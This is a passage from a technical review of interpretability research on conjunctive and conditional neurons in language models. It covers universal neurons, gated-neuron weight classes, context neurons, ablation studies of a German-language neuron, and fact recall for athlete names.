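For β = 2 and a cutoff at rank 10,000, the correlation is 0.99 at rank 1,000, 0.75 at rank 5,000 and 0.19 at rank 9,000. A feature's importance depends on both how common it is and how much it helps prediction. A conjunction can't be more common than either of its parts, which lowers its rank, but it may help prediction more, as "social security" may compared with "social". Under this model, conjunctive neurons are therefore probably underrepresented among universal neurons, but not necessarily absent.

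Even if conjunctive neurons pass this first filter, the single-label tests may assign them to the wrong family or to none. Both the filter and the tests can therefore miss conjunctive neurons. We can't infer from this how many there are, so we can't correct the results by a fixed factor.

A high correlation doesn't guarantee that two neurons have the same conditions, either. If one neuron fires on every "security" and its match fires only on "social security", their correlation is roughly the square root of the share of "security" tokens that follow "social". At 20%, this is 0.45, which is too low to qualify. At 50%, it is 0.71, which could qualify if the random mixtures had low enough correlations. Gurnee and colleagues also found many neurons within one model that seemed to duplicate each other, but few had nearly identical weights. One of their explanations is that these neurons respond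 to the same common features but different sets of rarer ones.

The roughly 95–99% of neurons that aren't universal may not all be mixtures. Cammarata's estimate, quoted by thezvi, is that about 90% of neuron poles have one main function. This is hard to reconcile with only recurring neurons being clean, although the estimate concerns a much larger model and relies on a contested definition. Two separately trained copies of a model could also divide the same subject into different clean neurons. One might have separate neurons for Canadian places and Canadian people, while the other separates Ontario from Quebec.

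### Training time and thresholds

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, examined five copies of GPT-2 small at three points in training. The number of universal neurons depended much more on the threshold than on the stage of training:

| Training steps | Excess correlation above 0.4 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
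| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

These shares are not directly comparable with the 4.16% for the finished model. Nandan and colleagues applied the threshold to each pair of copies separately, while Gurnee and colleagues applied it to the average over four comparisons. Nandan and colleagues also used 5 million tokens instead of 100 million, which gives less evidence about neurons that need a rare combination to fire.

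More than 80% of universal neurons were still universal at the next checkpoint. This share was highest in the last two layers, where it exceeded 90%, and lower in layers 2 to 5. Most universal neurons therefore seem to settle fairly early in training. Testing whether conjunctive neurons settle later, once the model has learned their separate conditions, would require labeling the neurons that appear between checkpoints.

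### Larger models and other architectures

The 2024 results don't show how the share of universal neurons changes with model size. GPT-2 small has a higher share than GPT-2 medium, which could mean that universal neurons become rarer as models grow. Gurnee and colleagues note that this would fit earlier evidence that neurons in larger models are harder to explain well in words, but they leave the question open until someone compares larger models trained from different seeds. Pythia-160M has as many layers and neurons as GPT-2 small but less than a third of the share, so something other than size must matter. The two models differ in training data, position encoding and the use of dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training.

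Dravid and colleagues compared existing models of up to about 30 billion parameters across the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families, so they did not have to train large models repeatedly. They matched models of similar size and counted a pair of neurons if each was the other's closest match by correlation. Untrained models had few matches, which did not increase consistently with model size.

In trained models, the number of matched neurons grew as the total number of neurons raised to a power between about 0.5 and 0.7. A model with 50 times as many neurons would have about 7 to 15 times as many matched ones, so their share would be three to seven times smaller. This is the best evidence so far that recurring neurons become proportionally rarer as language models grow. However, Dravid and colleagues' main count measures something different from the excess correlation, because it has no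 minimum correlation and no baseline of random mixtures.

Comparing model families also complicates the definition of a conjunction, because different tokenizers split the same text in different places. To handle this, Dravid and colleagues averaged activations over stretches of text whose boundaries both tokenizers share. If one tokenizer keeps a word whole and another splits it in two, a single-token detector in one model can match a two-token detector in the other. The two-token detector may need two conditions instead of one, although both neurons respond to the same word.

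The matched neurons were also more specialised in larger models. Code and mathematics were increasingly overrepresented among the 20 passages that activated each neuron most strongly as Pythia and Qwen2.5 models grew. A random sample of unmatched neurons showed no such trend. The shift could come from more neurons like "capital letters in Python", which would support the idea that larger models split general neurons into conditional ones. But it could also come from more neurons for code as a whole, or more detectors for symbols that occur mainly in equations.

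Dravid and colleagues used the average activation of one matched neuron in Pythia-6.9B to pick out JavaScript functions from a collection in six programming languages, and reached an F1 of 0.98. An unmatched neuron from the same layer, whose most strongly activating examples also looked like JavaScript, reached 0.09, barely better than the 0.06 from random selection. The matched neuron is clearly selective for JavaScript, but an average over a whole function can't show whether it fires on most tokens, as a context neuron would, or only on certain keywords when they appear in JavaScript.

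The matched neurons in Pythia were spread across the network, but their distribution by depth differed between model sizes. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, they were more concentrated in early layers. That unigram neurons in GPT-2 are early therefore doesn't mean that recurring neurons generally are. Neither study separately reports the depth of neurons with more than one condition.

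## Reading two input conditions from the weights of gated neurons

Probes, trigger counts and comparisons between models all depend on running a model on text, so they miss any condition that the text doesn't contain. A neuron's weights don't depend on the text, so they could in principle show all of its conditions. This looks especially promising for gated neurons, because each one reads two directions in the residual stream. But the two directions sometimes stand for the same thing, so reading two directions isn't enough to show that nearly every neuron in these models combines two conditions.

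### How a gated neuron works

A gated neuron multiplies two weighted sums of its input, after passing one of them through a nonlinear function. In SwiGLU, a common design, the activation is

activation = Swish(g·x) × (u·x)

Swish(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the residual-stream vector after normalisation, g is the gate vector and u is the input vector. Swish is a smooth function similar to ReLU. Swish(z) is close to z when z is large and positive and close to zero when z is large and negative, with a minimum of about −0.28 in between. The activation scales the neuron's output vector, as in an ungated neuron.

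Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, use an example in which the gate vector stands for "the next word should be a verb", and the input and output vectors both stand for "the next word is 'review'". The table gives this neuron's activation for some illustrative readings:

| Gate reading (verb expected) | Swish of the gate reading | Input reading ("review") | Activation |
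|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.86 | 2 | 5.72 |
| 3 | 2.86 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.86 | −2 | −5.72 |
| −1 | −0.27 | 2 | −0.54 |
| −1 | −0.27 | −2 | 0.54 |

Whether this neuron is conjunctive depends on its readings when a feature is absent. If the input reading is 0 without "review", the neuron is a good AND, even though it has no negative bias. It outputs 5.72 when both features are present, 0 for an expected verb alone, and only −0.54 for "review" alone. But if the input reading is −2 without "review", an expected verb alone produces an equally strong output of −5.72. The neuron's positive pole then fires for "verb expected AND 'review'", its negative pole fires for "verb expected AND NOT 'review'", and the neuron as a whole fires strongly whenever a verb is expected.

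The interaction from the four-cell test does not show whether a gated neuron stays silent for one feature alone, because it is non-zero for any gated neuron whose two readings respond to different features. If one feature affects only the gate reading and the other only the input reading, the interaction is the change in Swish multiplied by the change in the input reading. For gate readings of 3 or −1 and input readings of 2 or −2, this is about 3.13 × 4 = 12.5.

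The labels "positive" and "negative" are also arbitrary for gated neurons. Reversing both the input and output vectors flips the sign of the neuron's activations but leaves its effect on the model unchanged. A study that records only positive activations therefore covers only one of the two poles, and which one depends on how training happened to set the signs.

### Six classes from three cosines

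Gerstner and Schütze classified neurons by comparing what they read with what they write. For each neuron, they computed the cosine similarity between the gate and input vectors, the gate and output vectors, and the input and output vectors. Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. They analyzed 12 open models with about 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. The calculation takes less than a minute per model and covers every neuron, including those that would never fire on a test text.

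They treated a cosine as clearly different from zero if it was above 0.5 or below −0.5. Two of the three cosines determine the class:

| Input–output cosine | Gate–output cosine beyond ±0.5 | Gate–output cosine within ±0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | Enrichment | Conditional enrichment |
| Below −0.5 | Depletion | Conditional depletion |
| Within ±0.5 | Proportional change | Orthogonal output |

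The "review" neuron is an example of conditional enrichment. When a verb is expected, it strengthens whatever it reads, adding to "review" if the residual stream points toward that word and subtracting from it if the residual stream points away. A conditional depletion neuron has the opposite output vector, so when a verb is expected it subtracts from "review" if the residual stream points toward the word and adds to it if the residual stream points away. Both kinds of neuron reverse their behaviour if a verb is mildly unexpected, but at the readings in the table the effect is only about a tenth as strong.

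In plain enrichment and depletion neurons, all three vectors typically lie along one line, so the gate adds no separate condition. A proportional change neuron writes along its gate direction, and an orthogonal output neuron writes along neither direction it reads. The word "conditional" in these names describes a neuron's weights, not how it responds to text.

In Llama-3.2-3B, 25% of neurons write along a direction they read, meaning they belong to one of the five classes other than orthogonal output. The share reaches 50% in layers 7 to 11. Across the whole model, more than 80% of these neurons are in the conditional enrichment class, so that class contains at least a fifth of the model's neurons.

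Gerstner and Schütze give exact counts for OLMo-7B, which has 352,256 neurons:

| Class | Neurons | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional enrichment | 122,347 | 34.7% |
| Conditional depletion | 12,483 | 3.5% |
| Proportional change | 23,942 | 6.8% |
| Enrichment | 260 | 0.1% |
| Depletion | 847 | 0.2% |
| Orthogonal output | 192,377 | 54.6% |

These counts include 1,686 neurons that the paper calls atypical because their gate–input cosine doesn't fit the usual pattern for their class. About 45% of OLMo-7B's neurons write along a direction they read, compared with 25% in Llama-3.2-3B, which uses the same kind of gating.

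Training must have produced the alignment between input and output vectors, because it is too strong to be chance. OLMo-7B's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, and two random vectors in that many dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016. A cosine of 0.5 is 32 times as large.

But at a cosine of 0.5, the two directions are still 60 degrees apart, and only a quarter of the output vector's squared length lies along the input vector. Few neurons come close to a cosine of 1, so Gerstner and Schütze suggest that these neurons usually add something new but related, such as "Dublin" when the input is "Ireland". They also found no separate cluster of neurons with cosines near zero. Many orthogonal output neurons belong to the same broad clusters as the conditional ones, so a different threshold could change the shares noticeably.

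### Depth and the contrast with ungated models

In all 12 models, conditional enrichment is the main class among early-middle neurons that write along a direction they read. The median input–output cosine is positive in the early layers and negative in the last ones. Fewer late neurons write along a direction they read, and those that do often belong to the proportional change or depletion classes.

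Some models depart from this pattern in places. In Yi-6B, 68% of layer 0 neurons are conditional enrichment neurons. The share then drops to almost zero before rising again to around 25% in layers 11 to 17 of 32. In OLMo-1B, conditional depletion neurons are most common just after the middle of the model, making up 1,418 of the 8,192 neurons in layer 9 of 16.

Older ungated models look quite different. In GPT-2, Gurnee and colleagues found that the neurons that write against the direction they read are mostly in the earlier layers. Many of the token detectors that Voita and colleagues found in the first half of OPT also suppress the tokens that trigger them, although that result comes from the text that activates the neurons and their output weights, not from these cosines.

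The difference also appears in newer models. Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026), in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, trained ungated models with 29 to 405 million parameters. In the largest, 83% of neurons write against the direction they respond to, compared with half before training. The 83% includes every neuron with a cosine below zero, so it isn't comparable with the class shares above. In their models with four to twelve layers, almost no early neurons reinforce what they read, but a quarter to a half of those in the second half of the network do. This is roughly the reverse of the order in gated models.

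These studies don't isolate gating as the cause, because the models also differ in size and training data. But much of the evidence from probing, trigger counts and repeated training comes from Pythia, OPT and GPT-2, none of which has gated neurons. The share of conjunctive neurons and the layers that contain them could differ in gated models too.

### When two directions stand for one concept

Gerstner and Schütze found that the gate and input vectors are nearly orthogonal in most neurons. Most neurons therefore read two distinct directions, but these may not correspond to two distinct features. Random vectors are also nearly orthogonal, so the low cosines only show that training didn't align the two vectors closely.

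Their case studies include several neurons whose gate and input vectors both represent the same concept, which they call double checking. One conditional enrichment neuron in layer 28 of OLMo-7B promotes "well". Its gate and input readings are both positive when the residual stream already favours that word, and it activates most strongly on "Oh" in a passage that continues "Oh, well". An orthogonal output neuron in layer 29 promotes "there". Its gate and input vectors have a cosine of only −0.03, yet both respond to words such as "here". It activates most strongly on "or" in "here or there".

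A two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Let the gate vector be (1, 0), the input vector (0, 1), and the direction for the concept (1, 1). The first two are orthogonal, but each has a cosine of 1/√2, or about 0.71, with the third. Now compare a neuron that has these two reading vectors with one that uses (1, 0) for both:

| Residual-stream vector | Same vector twice | Two orthogonal vectors |
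|---|---|---|
| (2, 2), the full concept | 3.52 | 3.52 |
| (2, 0), only the first component | 3.52 | 0 |
| (0, 2), only the second component | 0 | 0 |
| (2, −2), conflicting components | 3.52 | −3.52 |

If the gate and input weight vectors are the same, the neuron activates strongly and positively anywhere in the half-plane where the first component is large and positive. If they are orthogonal, both components must be positive, which shrinks the region to a quadrant. The neuron can therefore detect one concept more precisely, and Gerstner and Schütze suggest that this may be why conditional classes are more common than unconditional ones. But this quadrant covers only positive activations; the neuron has an equally strong negative activation when the gate reading is positive and the input reading is negative (last row).

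The neuron in this example is an AND of two directions, but it is an AND of two features only if each direction represents something a person would recognise on its own. If the first component stands for cities and the second for France, the neuron is conjunctive and fires for French cities. If the components are two partial signs of the word "well" that a person would not recognise separately, the neuron detects one feature. The three cosines would be the same in both cases, so they cannot be used to tell the cases apart.

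Some of the conditional neurons are also close to the border between classes. The "well" neuron's gate and input vectors have a cosine of 0.48. If residual-stream vectors pointed equally often in every direction, both readings would be positive for 33% of them, compared with 25% for orthogonal vectors and 50% for identical ones. A conditional depletion neuron that promotes "these" has a gate–output cosine of −0.4992. At −0.5001, it would have been classified as unconditional depletion, although its behaviour would have been practically the same.

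Some neurons seem to read two different features. One proportional change neuron promotes "when" if its gate vector detects no sign of that word and its input vector detects words related to time. In an orthogonal output neuron in layer 30, the gate vector responds to words for authorities, such as "officials" and "spokesman", while the input vector responds to words that mark uncertainty, such as "reportedly". From the weights, this looks like a conjunctive neuron for unconfirmed official statements, but Gerstner and Schütze noticed it because it fires on "Philippines", which they could not explain.

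Neither of these two neurons belongs to a class with "conditional" in its name, while the "well" neuron does. The classes are therefore an inaccurate measure of conjunctions, since they include double-checking neurons that detect one concept and leave out neurons that may need two. The figure of at least a fifth for Llama-3.2-3B is the share of neurons with a certain arrangement of weights, and the share of conjunctive neurons could be higher or lower.

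The case studies can't provide a correction factor either. Gerstner and Schütze chose the main six from neurons that clearly promote or suppress particular output words, since these are easier to interpret. All six are in the last four layers. Only 48 of OLMo-7B's 121,673 typical conditional enrichment neurons, including the "well" neuron, are prediction neurons by their criteria. Further examples include layer 4 neurons that fire on names such as "Egypt" and "Ireland". In several of these, all three vectors have the same name among their top words, so double checking probably occurs in early layers too. But these neurons weren't a random sample, so we can't estimate how common double checking is in those layers.

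### When one direction stands for several features

A single reading vector can also respond to more than one feature. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) split gate vectors from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B into several parts. For each vector, they searched for a nearby direction that acts strongly on a few words in the vocabulary and weakly on the rest. They then masked those words and searched again, 50 times in all. They call the resulting directions vocabulary channels.

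To test the channels, they took the passages that activated each neuron most strongly and matched each passage to the channel that fit it best. Removing that channel from the gate vector brought the neuron's activation on the passage close to zero but hardly changed it on passages matched to other channels. Part of this difference is built into the test, because they matched passages to channels by the size of the channel's reading. In a second test, a language model chose which of five descriptions explained why the neuron fired on a passage. It picked the matching channel's description 49–60% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The channels therefore capture much, but far from all, of what activates these neurons.

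If both reading vectors have several channels, a gated neuron computes something like

(A₁ OR A₂ OR …) AND (B₁ OR B₂ OR …)

Crossed phrases are also a problem for gated neurons. If the gate reading is high after "social" or "prime", and the input reading is high at "security" or "factors", the neuron fires for all four combinations, including "social factors". It needs two conditions to fire, but it does not isolate any one phrase. A count based on its two vectors would miss this because it would treat each vector as a single condition.

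### How often the two readings agree

The angle between the reading vectors doesn't show how often both readings are positive on real text. To measure this, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) ran OLMo-7B on about 20 million tokens in *GLUScope*. For each neuron, they counted how often each of the four sign combinations of the gate and input readings occurred, and saved the strongest examples of each. This resembles the four-cell test, except that the cells are defined by the signs of the readings instead of the presence or absence of features.

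They examined one depletion neuron in the last layer in detail. Its output vector stands for "again", and its gate and input vectors both point in roughly the opposite direction.

| Gate reading | Input reading | Share of tokens | Pattern in the strongest examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Negative | 67.7% | The next word is usually an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "instead" |
| Negative | Negative | 17.3% | "Again" is the next word, or a plausible one |
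| Either | Positive | About 15% | No obvious pattern |

The two reading vectors have a cosine of 0.72, so the two readings would have the same sign about 75% of the time if residual-stream vectors pointed equally often in every direction. They had the same sign at most 32% of the time, because real residual-stream vectors favour some directions over others. Someone reading only the weights would therefore have misjudged when this neuron fires.

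The pattern is clearest when the gate is nearly closed. On "once" in "once again", for example, both readings are negative. Swish turns the negative gate reading into a small negative number, and multiplying this by the negative input reading gives a small positive activation that adds to "again". These activations reach only 1.58, while the neuron's largest activation of either sign has a magnitude of 5.12. A list of its strongest examples would therefore miss the one situation in which its connection to "again" is obvious, as would any method that treats a negative gate reading as "off".

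Gerstner and Schütze report a strong negative correlation between a neuron's input–output cosine and how often its gate reading is positive, though they give no figure for it. So neurons that strengthen what they read tend to have gates that seldom open. A gate that imposed a selective condition would be expected to behave this way, which makes conditional enrichment neurons better candidates for conjunctions. But a gate may also open rarely because it detects a single uncommon feature that the input vector detects as well.

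Rarely open gates also complicate the class names. Oh and colleagues point out that a usually closed gate can have a negative average value, so a neuron's average effect can have the opposite sign from the one its weights suggest. Suppose the gate reading of the "review" neuron is 3 on 5% of tokens and −1 on the rest. Swish then averages 0.05 × 2.86 − 0.95 × 0.27, or about −0.11. On average, this neuron slightly weakens "review" when the word is favoured, even though it strongly reinforces the word whenever a verb is expected.

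### Finding context conditions in an ungated model

An ungated neuron has only one reading vector, but tracing where its input comes from can still separate its conditions. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, a neuron receives the current token directly and earlier tokens through attention. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, used this separation to find neurons that respond to the surrounding text, almost without running the model.

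The method relies on six attention heads that spread their attention widely over earlier tokens. How much one of these heads attends to a token depends on the token's position and identity, divided by a total that makes all the attention weights add up to 1. Gibson found that this total varies fairly little between ordinary texts, so one can measure it on a single calibration text and then treat it as a constant. The heads' combined effect on a neuron's input is then approximately

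context contribution = sum over tokens of (position weight × token score)

The weights give each word in the vocabulary a fixed score for each neuron. Gibson ranked each neuron's scores by absolute value and kept the neuron if the 20th largest was above 5. The paper reports finding hundreds of context-sensitive neurons this way. GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons in each layer, so every hundred is about 3% of the first layer.

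One of these neurons distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. Its highest-scoring words include "favour", "Labour" and "BBC", and its lowest include "color", "center" and "Texas". It did not fire on the calibration text, so a search based on that text's activations would have missed it. Other neurons respond to astronomy, religion or code. Some overlap heavily. Gibson lists several for programming, and two for British English that have the same top words, so there are fewer distinct contexts than neurons.

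The approximation is good for typical text. Across 1,000 web texts, the estimated and true contributions of the six heads had a median correlation of 0.95, with about 14% of the variation unexplained. The approximation is less accurate for text with an unusual share of common words like "the". On the Bible, for example, it consistently underestimated the heads' contribution to a neuron for religious texts.

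These neurons depend on context, but the study doesn't show how many also depend on the current token, because Gibson fixed that token as "the" throughout. The Commonwealth English neuron could fire on nearly every token of British text, like the context neurons found by probing, or only on certain words in British text, which would make it conditional. The selection was also based on the input to each neuron's nonlinear function rather than the output. If a neuron's bias is strongly negative, even a large contribution from context may not make it fire without a suitable current token.

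Repeating the calculation with other current tokens would help distinguish these cases, at least in the first layer. Extending the method to newer models would be harder, because it works best when a model adds position information to the token vectors, as GPT-2 does, or adjusts attention by distance alone. Llama and many other gated models use rotary position encodings, so a word has no fixed score, and a head can score one word above another at some positions and below it at others.

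## Ablation and circuit studies

Comparing a neuron's activations on different texts can suggest that its firing depends on a second condition, but two texts usually differ in several ways. "Social security" and "airport security" differ in the first word, the likely topic and the likely next word. An intervention changes one signal inside the model without changing the text. If the model's response to a German phrase weakens when a researcher removes the signal for German, the response depends on that signal as well as on the phrase. Researchers have shown this convincingly in only a few cases, which provide more evidence about conditional responses than about individual conditional neurons.

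### Mean ablation and indirect effects

The simplest way to switch off a neuron is to fix its activation at zero, as Gurnee and colleagues did with context neurons. But suppose a neuron averages 2 on English text and 5 on German text. Later layers may rely on an input of at least 2, so setting the neuron to zero could disrupt them even on English text. Mean ablation fixes the activation at its average over some reference text. If the reference text is English, the neuron stays at 2, and the model loses only the information that its input is German.

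Ablating a neuron can change the prediction in two ways. The neuron's output vector reaches the end of the model through the residual stream, where it raises or lowers the scores of particular tokens. This is its direct effect. Its indirect effect comes from later layers, which read the neuron's output and change their own. Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023), in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, separated these effects by combining parts of a normal run with parts of a run in which they ablated the neuron:

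| Effect measured | Neuron's own output | Outputs of later layers |
|---|---|---|
| None (normal prediction) | Normal | From the normal run |
| Direct | Ablated | From the normal run |
| Indirect | Normal | From the ablated run |
| Total | Ablated | From the ablated run |

Each effect is the increase in loss compared with the normal prediction. The direct and indirect effects don't have to add up to the total effect, because the loss is not a linear function of the tokens' scores.

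A later neuron that fires for a phrase only in German text would contribute to the German neuron's indirect effect. A later neuron that responds to any German text, whatever the phrase, would also contribute, so an indirect effect doesn't prove that any neuron is conditional. One also has to show that the effect is specific to certain phrases.

### German phrases that depend on a German neuron

Quirke and colleagues studied the smallest Pythia model, which has 12,288 neurons in six layers. They used German and English text from the European Parliament to look for neurons whose activation on a token indicates the token's language. The best was neuron 669 in layer 3, with an F1 of 0.97. Fixing its activation at its average on English text raised the fully trained model's loss on German text by over 10%.

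Part of this was a direct effect, because the neuron raises the scores of common German tokens and hardly changes those of common English ones. To find out what the later layers do with its output, Quirke and colleagues searched for German trigrams that the model normally predicted well but predicted much worse when the neuron was ablated, with more of the effect coming through later layers than directly. They then tested each trigram after 20 random tokens drawn from the 100 most common in the German text. This removes the original sentence but still indicates that the text is German, so a good prediction must come from the trigram itself.

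In the fully trained model, ablating the German neuron raised the loss on the 189 selected trigrams by more than 100%, mainly through its effect on later layers. These layers' response to the trigrams is therefore conditional on the German neuron.

The increase has only a moderate effect on the model's predictions because the trigrams had a low loss to begin with. If the loss doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, the typical probability of the correct token falls from 82% to 67%. Quirke and colleagues write in their workshop abstract that the neuron serves to "unlock" the n-grams, but a doubled loss could also mean that the n-grams depend on it only partly. They also selected trigrams for a large effect, so the result doesn't show how many German phrases depend on the neuron.

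It is also unclear which neurons respond to the trigrams. The paper's abstract refers to "late layer neurons" that recognise German n-grams and activate only if the German neuron is active, but according to its discussion of related work, the contextual n-grams are not aligned with the neuron basis, meaning they don't correspond to single neurons. Both statements can be true if many neurons in layers 4 and 5 each contribute to many phrases.

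The experiments don't show how many of the later neurons are conjunctive, because they ablate one neuron in layer 3 and measure the combined effect of everything after it. The 4,096 neurons in the last two layers could include many that are both polysemantic and conjunctive, like the compound-word neurons in larger Pythia models. It could also be that none of them are conjunctive and the conjunctions appear only in a weighted sum of their outputs. The German neuron itself needs only one condition to fire. So this is the clearest demonstration of a conditional response in a language model, but it doesn't identify any conjunctive neurons.

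### How the dependence forms during training

Pythia's developers saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, throughout training. Around checkpoint 10, the model learned to predict most of the trigrams, and neurons that distinguish German from English appeared. But the trigram predictions hardly depended on neuron 669 until about checkpoint 30. For German text in general, the effect of ablating this neuron also grew slowly, from 0.4% at checkpoint 20 to over 10% at checkpoint 100.

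The model's predictions of the trigrams barely improved as this dependence grew, so it isn't obvious why the dependence formed. Quirke and colleagues suspect that it reduces interference, though they didn't test this. If the neurons that detect German phrases also partly respond to unrelated text, requiring a German signal would prevent some false matches. Since a model can make a response conditional without getting noticeably better at the task, two models that predict German equally well could have different numbers of conditional neurons.

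In total, 229 context neurons, or 1.9% of the model's neurons, reached an F1 of at least 0.85 at some checkpoint. Most soon fell below that score, with a steep drop between checkpoints 10 and 15, so the share in the finished model is much lower. Most also never had a noticeable effect on the loss when ablated. The probes compared German only with English, so a neuron that fires on any language except English would pass.

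### Joining first and last names

A person's name is a good test case because neither part is usually enough to identify the person. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball, but a model shouldn't therefore associate the name Michael Duncan with basketball. *Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023), a series of posts from Google DeepMind, studied how Pythia 2.8B recalls the sports of 1,500 athletes. It used athletes for whom the model gave the correct sport (baseball, basketball or American football) a probability above 50%.

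Google DeepMind first removed the parts of the model that weren't needed to match a person's name to their sport. In the simplified version for two-token names, attention layers 0 and 1 bring the first name to the position of the last name, where the vectors for the two names are added together. Feed-forward layers 2 to 6, which contain 51,200 neurons, turn this sum into a signal for the sport, and an attention head in layer 16 then reads the signal. This version still gave the right sport for 86% of the names in a filtered set.

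A linear probe on the sum of the two name vectors was right only about 50% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Some athletes probably have a distinctive token in their name, but for most, the feed-forward layers have to combine the two names.

The simplest hypothesis was that single neurons recall facts about a person in one step. These neurons would take names directly as input and output everything the model has stored about the person, and names would share neurons as in the bigram-sharing scheme. Google DeepMind tested this hypothesis in three ways.

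Cutting the connections between the five layers made predictions clearly worse, especially for connections from layer 2. Under the hypothesis, the layers work in parallel, so the cuts should have done little harm. This is weak evidence against the hypothesis, because layer 2 might only make a fixed change, such as doubling the vector for the last name, that later layers adapted to during training.

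If some neurons detect a person's full name, the same neurons should also matter for every fact about that person. The researchers found nine facts that the model knew about Michael Jordan and ablated each neuron in the five layers in turn. Different facts mostly depended on different neurons. The effects were moderately correlated for only one pair of facts, the year Jordan entered the NBA draft and the year of an Olympics, which are both dates. If some neurons do detect the full name, each seems to contribute to only some of the facts.

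The third test measured where the conjunction arises. It used the interaction from the four-cell test, which the researchers call the non-linear excess, and calculated it both before and after each neuron's activation function. This separates a neuron that computes a conjunction from one that inherits it. The table shows the difference for two idealised ReLU neurons, where C is a signal from an earlier layer that is 1 only for the full name:

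| Neuron | Stage | Both names | First only | Last only | Neither | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computes it: ReLU(A + B − 1) | Before ReLU | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| | After ReLU | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Inherits it: ReLU(C) | Before ReLU | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| | After ReLU | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The activation function raises the interaction from 0 to 1 in the neuron that computes the conjunction and leaves it unchanged in the other. For each athlete, the researchers added up these increases across the five layers, weighting each neuron by its direct effect on the attention head that reads the sport. They then divided the sum by the total interaction in the sport signal. The median ratio was about 0.23, whereas it would be close to 1 if the neurons that write the sport signal all computed their own conjunctions.

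The 23% figure means that, for a typical athlete, less than a quarter of the interaction came from neurons that combined the names themselves and passed the result straight to the attention head. The rest involved at least one intermediate step. The figure is not the share of neurons that are conjunctive, because a layer 6 neuron that reads a conjunction computed in layer 3 would lower the ratio but still fire only for the full name.

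The ratio may also include neurons that aren't conjunctive, because the researchers treat a negative interaction as the sign of an OR, but a soft OR gives a positive interaction. They caution that the analysis required many subjective choices, such as how to treat neurons with a negative interaction before the activation function, although other choices gave similar results.

Nanda and colleagues could not trace the lookup to particular neurons or even to a single layer. The most notable exception was a neuron in layer 5 that fires more for baseball players than for other athletes, with an AUC of 0.89. Mean ablation of this neuron raised the loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, while setting it to zero raised the loss to 0.559, so the measured effect depends heavily on the ablation method.

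The baseball neuron partly strengthens an existing baseball signal. But it still separated the players with an AUC of 0.83 after the researchers removed the directions associated with that signal from its input weights. It could therefore be responding to many individual names, a general sign of baseball, or both. On Wikipedia text, it also fired on "External" in "External Links" and on "goal" in "goalkeeping", so it is probably polysemantic.

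A further experiment suggests that early layers combine first and last names even when the result is useless. If a layer treated the two names separately, its average output for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would equal its average output for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. The researchers measured the distance between these averages on a scale where 0 means they are equal and 1 means they are no closer than averages for arbitrary names. Most of the five layers scored 0.6 to 0.7, compared with 0.2 to 0.4 after the researchers randomly shuffled their weights. The scores were similar for unfamiliar names.

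Some conjunctive neurons may therefore fire for combinations that the model does not use. Google DeepMind makes a related point about features such as "the word 'the' in a mathematical text". If a layer receives signals for both the word and the type of text, its nonlinearity may produce a response to the combination even if no later layer uses that response. A count based on firing would include such neurons, but a count based on their effect on the output would exclude them.

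### Circuits in a gated model

A circuit is a set of components that accounts for most of a model's behaviour on one task. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced circuits of single neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, whose neurons are gated. One task was subject–verb agreement, where the model should continue "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is". They measured how much higher the model scores the correct verb than the other one, and gave each neuron an attribution score:

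attribution = (activation on the original − activation on the altered sentence) × slope

The slope is how much the difference between the verbs' scores changes per unit of the neuron's activation. The method, called RelP, estimates the slope by treating the nonlinear steps as fixed for the current sentence, so one backward pass gives an estimate for every neuron. Arora and colleagues kept the neurons with the largest scores and tested them by mean ablation in the original model.

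A good circuit should reproduce the behaviour when everything else is ablated, and the behaviour should disappear when the circuit is ablated. For example, suppose the full model scores "are" 4 points above "is", and the difference is 0 with all neurons ablated. If the circuit alone gives a difference of 3.8, its faithfulness is 3.8/4 = 0.95. If ablating only the circuit leaves a difference of 0.2, its completeness score is 0.2/4 = 0.05, where 0 is best. About 200 neurons, or 0.04% of the model's neurons, were enough for nearly perfect scores. The number of distinct neurons may be lower, because the method counts a neuron separately at each token position.

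Arora and colleagues describe five important neurons from a circuit for sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars have". The last column of this table gives the conditions that their descriptions imply:

| Neuron | Pole | What it fires on | Implied conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 17, no. 4140 | Positive | Plural nouns in several languages | Plural, perhaps also noun |
| Layer 19, no. 12056 | Negative | Plural subjects in English | Plural, subject, English |
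| Layer 29, no. 10537 | Both | Positions before forms of "be" in several languages | Expected next word |
| Layer 30, no. 11158 | Positive | "It" in English | One word |
| Layer 30, no. 11158 | Negative | Singular nouns and pronouns in Russian | Singular, Russian |
| Layer 30, no. 13476 | Positive | The end of English phrases such as "Chen and Sandino" | Name, preceded by "and" |
| Layer 30, no. 13476 | Negative | Plural nouns and verbs outside English | Plural, not English |

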